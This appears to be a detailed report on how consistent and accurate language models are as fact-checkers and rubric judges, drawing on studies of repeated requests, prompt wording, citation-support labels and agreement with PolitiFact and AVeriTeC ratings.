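This kind of variation affects close verdicts most. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), it has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in grading answers against a criterion. Jev, a model that returns a probability with its verdict, graded the same chemistry answers five times and changed about 3 per cent of its verdicts at least once. All the cases where it changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A verdict that changes on repetition is therefore a fair sign that the model was close to undecided.

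### Identical requests to commercial models

Most people use models on someone else's servers and control few of these conditions. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment*, measured what these users get when they send the same request repeatedly.

Each prompt contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement from US regulatory guidance. The model had to answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. This resembles fact-checking, since the model reads evidence, picks a label and can abstain. But it is easier in some ways, because the model doesn't have to find the documents, work out what a politician meant or choose between good and bad sources.

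In October 2026, Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven models, each through two commercial routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Each of these fourteen deployments received every prompt five times a day on two consecutive days. Twelve changed their label for at least one prompt, ten of them within the first day. The table gives the first day's results through each developer's own service.

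| Model | Prompts with a changed label (of 70) | Prompts with changed evidence (of 70) | Chance that two runs differ in label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 | 9.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 10.3% |

The last column is the most useful for someone who asks once, because it shows how often a second answer would agree with the first. For Claude Opus 5.5, the two would agree about 92 per cent of the time. The zeros mean only that Suzuki saw no change. Even if each run had a 10 per cent chance of giving a different answer, five identical answers to a prompt would still be quite likely.

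One changed label shows how this happens. The guidance specified at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 quoted precision studies that used ten meters and answered "satisfied". In another, it quoted different studies from the same document, with five meters and two measurements on each, and answered "not satisfied". The other three runs that day gave "cannot determine". Human experts could easily disagree in the same way about which studies the requirement covers.

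In twelve of the fourteen deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the label did. The other two, both running Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed neither the passages nor the label on the first day. Some of this variation is harmless, because different passages can support the same conclusion. But someone who rechecks a verdict may get the same label with different evidence behind it.

Only one of the seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5, actually ran at temperature zero. Four rejected the setting, and the two Gemini models accepted it but ignored it. Even at zero, Haiku changed its label on four prompts when run through Anthropic's own service.

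Reducing the models' reasoning didn't help either. Of the eight deployments that allowed it, seven changed their labels on more prompts than before. Through OpenAI's service, GPT-6 Luna changed its labels on 42 prompts, up from 14, though a few of its answers hit the length limit and counted as changes. These results seem to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that the reasoning models varied most. Perhaps longer reasoning makes the text less repeatable but gives the model more chances to reach the same label by another path. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't test this explanation.

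Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server with the batch-size problem fixed, and all 700 outputs were identical. With the fix switched off and eight senders using the server at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on five. These results are good evidence for Thinking Machines Lab's explanation, at least on that server. The run took 18 per cent longer with the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put the average slowdown for another serving system at about 34 per cent.

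Suzuki didn't compare the assessments with expert judgements, so none of this shows which were right.

### The effect of the instructions

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, changed the prompt as well as repeating the request, and the effect was far larger than that of repetition alone. They gave three models 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real study that it cited. The models could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information".

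The evidence was either the full study or selected passages from it, and the prompt was either short or gave more detailed fact-checking instructions. Each combination ran three times at temperature 0.1. In the table, "incorrect" is the average share of claims judged incorrect, which was the right verdict for every claim. "Consistent" is the share of claims that received the same verdict in all three runs.

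| Model and evidence | Short prompt: incorrect | Short prompt: consistent | Detailed prompt: incorrect | Detailed prompt: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full study | 32.54% | 71.43% | 74.60% | 72.62% |
| GPT-5, passages | 42.46% | 77.38% | 69.05% | 95.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full study | 19.84% | 87.80% | 44.58% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, passages | 34.52% | 95.24% | 48.02% | 97.62% |
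| Qwen3-32B, full study | 39.68% | 80.95% | 73.41% | 85.71% |
| Qwen3-32B, passages | 31.75% | 79.76% | 76.98% | 86.90% |

With full studies and the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, gave every claim the same verdict three times. Yet it called only 44.58 per cent of these false claims incorrect and 38.55 per cent correct. Asking again would never have exposed those errors. (The paper's text calls 44.58 per cent Claude's best result and gives 100 per cent consistency for passages too, but neither statement matches its own table.)

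On full studies, the detailed prompt raised the share of "incorrect" verdicts from GPT-5, released in August 2025, from 32.54 to 74.60 per cent, while the model's consistency barely changed. Repeated tests with only one of the prompts would not have revealed this difference.

Most of that rise came from claims that GPT-5 had previously labelled "not enough information". The share of claims with that label fell from 46.83 to 9.52 per cent, while the share labelled "correct" fell only from 20.63 to 15.87 per cent. The detailed prompt mainly made GPT-5 give a definite verdict more often. That was bound to look like an improvement because every claim in the test was false, so "incorrect" was always the right answer. The test can't show how many true claims the same prompt would make GPT-5 reject.

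The models did even better with a different prompt and no evidence beyond what they had retained from training. GPT-5 called 84.92 per cent of the claims incorrect, Qwen3-32B 82.14 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 76.59 per cent. Ghafoor and colleagues note that the claims and the expert reviews of them are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Citing a real study may also make a claim look better supported than it is.

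The consistency figures are stricter than Suzuki's because a claim counts as inconsistent if even one of its three runs differs. Comparing two runs at a time would raise GPT-5's 72.62 per cent to at most 82 per cent. With only 84 claims and no confidence intervals, differences of a few points between models mean little, but a shift of 42 points is hard to attribute to chance.

Comparing two prompts fairly requires repeating both. If a reworded question gets a new answer, the wording may be responsible, or the model might have changed its answer anyway. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested 15 questions about bird flu and five variants of each, asking every version 30 times. Variation within one wording shows the effect of sampling, and any additional variation between wordings shows the effect of phrasing.

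### Evidence order and search results

Changing the order of the evidence also changes the prompt. A model processes the articles as one long text, so swapping two of them alters the calculations that lead to the verdict, even if a person might consider the order irrelevant. When two labels are nearly tied, the swap can change which one the model picks.

When the model has to find its own evidence, the same search can return different results, even from a fixed collection of documents. Suzuki rebuilt the same index in Elasticsearch, a common search program, and the results changed for 3 of 33 queries. Many search programs save time by approximating the closest matches, and the approximation can depend on how the index was built.

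Small changes of this kind may not matter much. When Suzuki moved the whole Gemma system to another type of chip, the retrieved passages changed in 126 of 776 assessments, and four of those 126 (about 3%) received a new label. The prompt stayed exactly the same in the other 650, and 30 of them (about 5%) received a new label. The new chip's different rounding was enough to change labels by itself, and the altered passages did not visibly add to the effect.

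The open web changes far more than a fixed collection. Pages appear and disappear, and publishers decide which AI companies may use their work. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots by Stanford University's HAI institute, found that they differed in how often they cited the BBC. It attributes this partly to the BBC's restrictions on automated copying, since chatbots from companies that comply will cite the BBC less, however good their search is. A new licensing deal could therefore change a chatbot's evidence, and perhaps its verdict, even if the claim and the model stay the same.

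### The model behind the name

Some product names point to whichever version of a model is newest, so the same request can reach a different model next month. In the grading study, the main requests went to "jev-latest", and the researchers' logs for those runs didn't record which version answered.

Even specifying the exact model version may not guarantee the same label. Through both of Google's routes, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each of Suzuki's prompts the same label five times in one day, but one or two labels changed the next day. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its output on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only two through Amazon's, with the same version and settings. Suzuki could observe these services only from outside, so the reasons are unknown.

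Members of the public face all these causes at once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria, including consistency, which they defined as giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. That is a sensible standard for chatbots, because two answers can be worded differently and still mean the same thing.

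Full Fact describes its results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and it reports clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Answers also repeatedly used outdated information or presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

A daily test of this kind resembles ordinary use more than repeated requests with fixed documents do, but it makes it harder to tell why answers differ. If Monday's answer differs from Sunday's, the model may have sampled different words, found different pages or been replaced by a newer version. The facts may also have changed. If a chatbot gives the same answer before and after a change in the law, its second answer is wrong even though it is consistent with the first.

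## Why is "partially supported" the hardest verdict to agree on?

Suppose a councillor says a new bridge cost £40 million and opened in 2019. Official records confirm the cost but give 2020 as the opening year. Two people can agree on these facts and still choose different verdicts, because there are several sensible ways to combine two findings into one label.

| Rule | Verdict on the bridge claim |
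|---|---|
| Every part must hold | Not supported |
| Count the share of parts that hold | Half true |
| Judge the central part | Supported if the argument was about money, refuted if it was about the date |
| Judge the overall impression | Mostly true, unless the wrong year misleads people about something important |

Requiring every part to hold is the simplest rule. Annotators for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) could call a claim supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied all of it, including names, dates, numbers and places. But this rule gives the bridge claim the same label as a claim that is wrong about everything, and people still have to decide what the evidence "clearly implies". On claims where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97 per cent of the "supported" labels from VeriScore, an automatic checking method, but only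 65 per cent of its "unsupported" labels.

The result of counting the parts depends on how the checker divides the sentence, even though this method seems more precise. If "the bridge has opened" counts as a separate part, two of three parts hold instead of one of two. To judge the central part, the checker has to know what the speaker was arguing. The sentence is right on the central part if a councillor is using it to defend the budget, but wrong if a mayor who left office in December 2019 is using it to take credit for the opening. The overall impression depends on the audience. The wrong date would matter little to most listeners, unless the builders had promised to finish in 2019 and the error hides a delay.

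The middle label also covers very different situations. On the citation scale that Thakur and colleagues used, the bridge claim would get "partial support" from a passage that gives 2020 as the opening year, and also from one that confirms the cost but never mentions the opening. The scale has no label for contradiction, so a claim that is partly wrong gets the same label as one that may be entirely right.

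"Partial support" sits between "full support" and "no support", so judges can mistake it for either one. Professionals have similar trouble with middle ratings. Lim found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post agreed much less often on claims in the "half true" to "mostly false" range, and coders have struggled to classify "mixed" answers from xAI's chatbot Grok.

### People and GPT-4o on 6,742 citations

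The largest set of figures on partial support comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST runs. In 2024, research teams entered 45 systems that answered real Bing queries and cited passages for each sentence. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and people trained by NIST then graded the first passage cited for each sentence. The passages were mostly 500 to 1,000 characters long. GPT-4o saw one sentence and one passage at a time and returned only a label.

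People made 6,742 judgements on 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and they matched GPT-4o on 56 per cent of them. The table shows the percentage of judgements for each combination of human and GPT-4o labels. Some figures are in the paper and the rest follow from its totals.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
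| People: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| People: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

People rated 35 per cent of the citations as "no support", while GPT-4o gave that rating to 18 per cent. By far the most common mismatch was a citation that people rated as giving no support and GPT-4o rated as giving some.

Thakur and colleagues give no kappa for this comparison, but the totals are enough to calculate one. Chance agreement is 34 per cent, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33. With linear weights, it rises to about 0.43.

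GPT-4o and the human judges agreed least on "partial support". Measured against the human labels, GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.70 for full support, 0.52 for no support and 0.39 for partial support. In five out of six mismatches, either GPT-4o or the human chose "partial support". Only 7 per cent of all judgements were split between full support and no support.

Some mismatches were plain mistakes. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the passage said the same, but the human judge chose "no support". Human judges tended to overlook statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and may sometimes have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or chose "partial support" because the passage was about the right topic.

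Other cases are harder to call mistakes. One sentence said that the age difference between Swift, who was 20, and Taylor Lautner, who was 17, made their relationship controversial. The passage called the relationship "possibly illegal in many states". Thakur and colleagues count this as full support and GPT-4o's "partial support" as an error. But the passage doesn't mention anyone objecting to the relationship, so a strict reader could agree with GPT-4o's verdict.

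Sentences with more parts should be even harder to agree on. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next year's contest, in which the organisers replaced short queries with requests of several sentences and kept the check on citations. In a sample answer, Qwen3 32B, a 2025 model, cites one passage for a whole sentence saying that pay gaps persist in sport, that both women and college athletes lose out, and that this raises ethical questions.

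### Seeing the model's label first

For another 14 topics, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They matched it in 72 per cent of 4,165 judgements, which gives a kappa of about 0.57 by the same calculation.

Seeing GPT-4o's label may have led people to agree with it. A judge who can't decide between "partial" and "none" can easily accept whichever one is already on the screen. If that happened often, it would explain why agreement rose most where people were least sure. The F1 score for partial support rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with rises of 0.11 for full support and 0.12 for none. Thakur and colleagues also think that people accepted GPT-4o's label unless it was obviously wrong. The most serious kind of mismatch, in which GPT-4o chose "full support" and the person chose "no support", did not become rarer. It accounted for 5.9 per cent of judgements made from scratch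 and 6.3 per cent of those made with the label visible.

A more favourable explanation is that a label contradicting a judge's first impression may prompt a second reading, in which the judge finds a sentence they had overlooked. The two groups of judgements also covered different topics, and the 14 topics may have been easier. To separate these explanations, researchers could give both groups the same citations and deliberately show some wrong labels. Until then, 56 per cent is the better estimate of how often people and GPT-4o agree independently.

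### Re-judging the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues then tried to find out whether GPT-4o or the original human judge was right. They drew about 15 disputed citations from each topic, 537 in all, and gave them to another person and to Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. Neither saw the earlier labels. On the disputes from the 22 from-scratch topics, the new person matched GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time (kappa 0.29) and the original human judge 31 per cent (kappa −0.03). The researchers conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges.

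The contrast looks larger than it is because the sample contains only citations on which GPT-4o and the original judge disagreed. Agreeing with GPT-4o on any of them means disagreeing with the original judge. The effect is clearest for Llama, which had the same instructions as GPT-4o. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original judges. Its kappa with the original judges would almost certainly have been positive on the full set, which includes all the citations on which they and GPT-4o agreed.

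GPT-4o's 20-point lead applies only to the 44 per cent of citations where it and the original judge disagreed. On the other 56 per cent, the new person must match both or neither, so those citations can't favour either side. Across all citations, the lead is therefore roughly 9 points, and it shows only that one new person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with NIST's judges.

The additional person may also have been more lenient. On the disputed citations, the original judges most often chose "no support" (47 per cent), the two models chose "partial support" about half the time, and the new person chose "full support" half the time. GPT-4o was more lenient than the original judges, so a lenient person would match it more often even if the original judges had applied the definitions correctly. A fairer test would have several people re-judge a random selection of all the citations, which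 could also catch mistakes that GPT-4o and the original judge shared.

### Strict and lenient judges

Newer models differ from people, and from one another, in how strictly they judge claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three models to judge whether sources supported a search tool's claims. The models agreed with one human annotator on 90 to 95 per cent of about 100 claims, but with a second annotator on only 80 to 90 per cent of a different set. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.2 applying their criterion for overstated claims more strictly to borderline cases.

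Two models can also differ in how readily they call a claim "supported". In *Peerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers. When they judged claims against replies from the papers' authors, Claude often chose "partially supported" or "not supported" where GPT-5-mini chose "supported". A person who didn't know which model had given which label settled the disagreements. They sided with GPT-5-mini 49 per cent of the time and with Claude 41 per cent, and rejected both labels in the remaining 10 per cent or so.

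Still, a middle label doesn't always lead to low agreement. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and the model DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 70 clinical claims as fully, partially or not supported by quotations. The two people had a kappa of 0.85 with each other, and 0.86 and 0.81 with the model. Each claim came with an exact quotation, so the judges probably had less text to search and fewer chances to overlook something than the people at TREC. In the few mismatches with the model, the person always chose more support than the model did. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can apply "partially supported" consistently when the evidence is specific.

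### What happens when a finer label is added

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small pilot in which agreement fell sharply after one finer label was added. Models answered three-part questions from reference material that covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70 per cent is enough. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged how the answer handled each part. Mohammadi labelled some of the same answers by hand without seeing Haiku's verdicts.

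In the first round, the labels mainly distinguished parts the model had answered from the material, parts it had left unanswered and parts it had filled in with unsupported claims. Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts (kappa 0.89). Both disagreements were about a correct answer that came with an unsupported claim, so Mohammadi added a label for that case. In the second round, the two agreed on only 18 of 30 parts, and kappa fell to 0.45.

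The new label probably caused only some of that fall. Four of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's own errors about refusals, which had nothing to do with added claims. Each round also covered only ten answers, and the answers differed between rounds. The only human labeller was the person who had written the rules.

After Mohammadi clarified the rules, a third round gave a kappa of 0.52 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.61 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of the remaining disagreements were about answers that Mohammadi, but not the judge, rated as going beyond the material. Some of these answers made the material sound more definite than it was. For example, if the material reads "most programmes require 6.5" and the answer gives 6.5 as the score needed, the number is right but "most" is missing. Splitting the question into parts does not solve this, because a single part can be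 almost right.

The choice of judge also affected which model looked better. As judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 found added claims in about a quarter of the parts that the material covered, both in its own answers and in those of Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 56 per cent of those parts in Haiku's answers and 41 per cent in Llama's. By Haiku's verdicts, Haiku handled 54 per cent of parts correctly and Llama 44 per cent. By Sonnet's verdicts, the figures were 30 and 32 per cent, too close to show which model did better.

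### Fewer labels, higher scores

If extra labels lower agreement, removing them should raise it. Sahitaj and colleagues scored the same 17,856 PolitiFact claims with five, three and two labels. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, with web evidence. "Guessing" means choosing labels at random in the proportions found in the data. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the gap between guessing and a perfect score the model closed.

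| Labels | Accuracy | Guessing | Progress from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 40.5% | 21.3% | 24% |
| Three | 58.9% | 37.1% | 35% |
| Two | 73.4% | 50.1% | 47% |

With fewer labels, a guess is more likely to be right, but the last column shows that this explains only part of the improvement. Most of the rest comes from no longer counting near misses, such as "mostly true" for a claim rated "true", as errors.

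How much agreement improves depends on which labels the researchers merge. In the TREC figures, treating "partial support" as "no support" raises kappa from 0.33 to about 0.47. Treating it as "full support" raises kappa only to about 0.37, because this keeps the distinction between some support and none, which people and GPT-4o disagreed about most.

The same pattern appears outside fact-checking. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert and Llama 3.3 70B each recorded whether models maintained, modified, replaced or abandoned a claim after a user challenged it. Their kappa was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was only slightly higher, at 0.54. Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "replaced" with "abandoned" raised the kappa between the expert and Llama to 0.67. The expert and Llama agreed fairly well on whether a model had kept its claim, but less well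 on how much the claim had changed.

Merging the labels into two loses information, because readers can't tell from the verdict that the bridge claim is right about the money but a year off on the date.

### The rare labels in AVeriTeC

None of AVeriTeC's four labels is "partially supported", but systems do badly on the two that are not clear-cut, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

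The figures come from two contests. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 contest, which had 21 entries. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 contest, which had seven. The 2025 entries had to use open models, run on a single graphics chip and average no more than a minute per claim. The table gives the share of claims that earned credit, which again required both a correct verdict and suitable evidence.

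| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 winner | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2024 average | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2025 winner | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2025 average | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The lower scores in 2025 do not mean that fact-checking systems got worse. The 2025 rules excluded GPT-4o, which the 2024 winner had used, and the organisers also changed the claims and how they scored evidence. But scores for the two rare labels were low in both years.

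One reason is that these labels hardly affect the total score. In 2025, only 1.7 per cent of the 1,000 test claims were "conflicting" and 4.2 per cent "not enough evidence". In 2024, one team, Papelo, blocked its system from using either label because the model predicted them too often. The team still came fifth, despite scoring zero on both labels.

The scores are also imprecise because conflicting claims are rare. The 2025 test had about 17, so the winner's score of 0.06 amounts to one correct verdict. In the AVeriTeC sample for *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), six of the 100 claims were conflicting, so one more correct verdict would raise accuracy on that label by 17 percentage points.

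Poor searches can't be the whole explanation. After each contest, people (mostly members of competing teams) read evidence that the systems had found and gave their own verdicts on the claims. In 2024, the systems had given the same verdict in 85 per cent of the cases that people judged "refuted" and 76 per cent of those they judged "supported", but in only 36 per cent for "conflicting" and 22 per cent for "not enough evidence". In 2025, the figures for "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" were 6 and 24 per cent. In both years, when people chose either of these two rarer labels, the systems had most often answered "refuted". The people and the systems had the same evidence, so they must have read it differently. The numbers are small, though, with only 28 "conflicting" cases in 2024.

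Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested four open models on 300 AVeriTeC claims without requiring them to search for evidence. They gave the models the annotators' evidence, mixed with passages about other claims. They also made the rare labels more common in the sample, with 45 claims for each. The models ran with their reasoning switched off.

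| Model | "Not enough evidence" claims correct (of 45) | "Conflicting" claims correct (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 42 | 0 |

The models recognised most of the "not enough evidence" claims, partly because they used that label so often. Qwen 3.5 27B chose it 151 times and was right 38 times, about a quarter of the time. As a result, it got only 44 of the 105 supported claims right, while the smaller Qwen model got 72. The models almost never labelled conflicting claims correctly, even when given the right evidence. The tests did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they would do better.

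People are not perfectly reliable on these labels either. AVeriTeC's two sets of annotators gave the same verdict on about 71 per cent of claims (a free-marginal kappa of 0.619). Most claims in the dataset are refuted, so agreement on the rare labels could be much lower without noticeably changing the average. To work on the 2024 test set, annotators needed to get only just over half of the verdicts right in training. Some of the systems' apparent errors on these labels may therefore be errors in the reference verdicts.

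The "conflicting" label also combines two problems, cherry-picking and disagreement between sources. In a possible case of cherry-picking, the American politician Morgan Griffith claimed in November 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators found evidence that emissions fell by 12 per cent, from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but also that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4 per cent in 2018. The reference verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", but someone who thought the long-term fall was the central point could reasonably have chosen "supported".

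A mechanical rule does not solve this. The first system that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built for AVeriTeC called a claim conflicting whenever it classified one piece of evidence as supporting the claim and another as refuting it. Even with the annotators' evidence, only 10 per cent of its "conflicting" verdicts were right. Its F1 score was 0.15 for conflicting claims and 0.59 for "not enough evidence". The system often mistook background information about a supported claim for evidence against it.

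Even a system that classified every piece of evidence correctly would need to decide when a disagreement is serious enough to count as conflicting evidence. If the bridge authority's records give 2020 as the opening year and an anonymous blog gives 2019, few people would call the evidence conflicting, but many would if the 2019 date came from the contractor's completion certificate.

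## How closely do model verdicts match professional ratings?

Language models match professionals' true-or-false verdicts much more often than their graded ratings. The best scores on graded ratings come from tests that let the models look up the published rating, so they are a poor guide to how a model would judge a claim nobody has checked yet.

In the first tests, models matched simple verdicts more often than graded ones. In 2023, Hoes, Altay and Bermeo compared GPT-3's verdicts with PolitiFact's. According to DeVerna and colleagues, the model matched nearly 70 per cent of them when the ratings were reduced to true and false. On the six-point scale, it got 47 per cent of the "mostly true" claims right, its best result, but only 10 per cent of the "true" ones. A year later, Quelle and Bovet found that access to Google search improved models' true-or-false verdicts, but accuracy on the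 six ratings still ranged from 0 to 86 per cent. In a 2025 test of 228 claims, models such as Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had macro F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.48.

### Fifteen models on 6,137 PolitiFact claims

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all released in 2024 or early 2025. They collected PolitiFact's fact-checks from 2007 to October 2024 and compared the models on the same 6,137 claims. Each prompt gave the claim, who made it and PolitiFact's definitions of its ratings.

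Some of the models could reason at length before answering, and some could search the web. Every model was also tested with summaries of PolitiFact articles added to the prompt. GPT-3.5 condensed 24,451 articles to a paragraph each, and a search program picked the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. The table gives macro F1 scores for ten of the models. The search scores in the two GPT-4o rows come from separate versions that OpenAI built for searching.

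| Model | Claim only | With web search | With six summaries, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | not tested | 0.90 |
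| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | not tested | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

When given only the claim, the standard models did badly, with macro F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.32. GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's exact rating for 27 per cent of the claims. Answering "false" every time would have matched 31 per cent, but with a macro F1 of only 0.08. Two professional outlets choose the same label only about two-thirds of the time, but that is still far more often than GPT-4o matched PolitiFact.

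Reasoning made little difference when DeVerna and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a standard model from the same company. Three of the four reasoning models did better, by an average of 0.06. Most of that came from o1, which beat GPT-4o by 0.12, while o3-mini beat GPT-4o by only 0.01. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by about 0.35, but both Gemini models did slightly worse with search. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking never included one. The Gemini scores are about what one would expect if the models hardly used their search results, though a missing link doesn't prove that a model found nothing.

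### The sources that the search models cited

GPT-4o Search gave at least one link in 64 per cent of its answers. Fact-checking sites were the most common type of source, followed by news outlets and government sites. PolitiFact was the most common individual site, and the top ten also included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN.

DeVerna and colleagues rated the cited sites for reliability and political leaning. The reliability scores came from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100. The political scores came from a dataset based on who had shared each site's links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, and they range from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for one that only Republicans shared.

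The most common combination was a reliability score of 100 and a leaning of −0.3, which are PolitiFact's scores. More generally, the GPT models tended to cite highly rated sites that Democrats shared more than Republicans did. This remained true when the researchers left PolitiFact out, and when they replaced NewsGuard's scores with another set of ratings.

DeVerna and colleagues call this a strong liberal bias in the sources, but the leaning score describes a site's audience, not its articles. They also acknowledge that the pattern could come from the models, the search system or the range of reliable sites available. A lean in the sources does not necessarily cause a lean in the verdicts. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing the errors on claims by Democrats with those on claims by Republicans.

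### Did the models judge the claims or find the answers?

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the search program put the summary of the right article among the top six for 98 per cent of claims. The scores above 0.8 in the last column are therefore weak evidence of fact-checking ability, since a model only had to recognise which summary was about the claim and repeat its label. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, mostly failed even at this.

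GPT-4o Search with summaries had the best result, matching PolitiFact on 92 per cent of claims. About three-fifths of its errors were on claims rated "pants on fire", and it seems to have called most of these "false". The prompt usually included the correct rating, so those mistakes have little to do with weighing evidence.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment supports the claim about access better than the claim about reasoning. It shows that a model with a good database of finished fact-checks can reproduce the ratings in it. To show that the models can turn evidence into a rating, they would have had to remove the ratings from the summaries.

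Web search can also lead a model to the verdict it is being tested against. GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 per cent of its answers, and GPT-4o mini Search did so in 44 per cent. The overall accuracy of GPT-4o Search was 77 per cent, which is higher than the usual agreement between two professional outlets, so an independent checker would probably disagree with PolitiFact more often than GPT-4o Search did.

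But copying from the linked articles can't explain the whole improvement. Even if GPT-4o Search got every claim right when it linked to PolitiFact's article, it must have got at least 57 per cent of the others right to reach 77 per cent overall. This is about twice GPT-4o's accuracy without search. Some of those correct answers may be based on real evidence. Others may be based on the PolitiFact article without linking to it, or on the same conclusion from Snopes or a news report.

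In this experiment, the claims most like unchecked ones were those for which the search program had missed the right summary. The models had instructions to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but they often gave a rating anyway. Such claims were rare, so they hardly affected the overall scores.

*Althea* (2026) describes a fact-checking tool and reports a test of several public services on ten claims that professionals had already checked. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, got all ten right. For a claim about a house that the Obamas had supposedly owned, one service displayed Snopes's rating of "false". Finding the published answer is what a model should do when someone asks about an old rumour, but it depends on a fact-checker such as Snopes having already checked the claim.

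### How to separate the two

The cleanest test would start before the fact-check is published. Fact-checkers could tell researchers which claims they were working on, and the researchers could put each claim to a model immediately and again after the article appeared. The first score would measure how well the model judges new claims. A third run, after publication but with all fact-checks blocked, would separate any improvement due to the published answer from improvement due to other new evidence.

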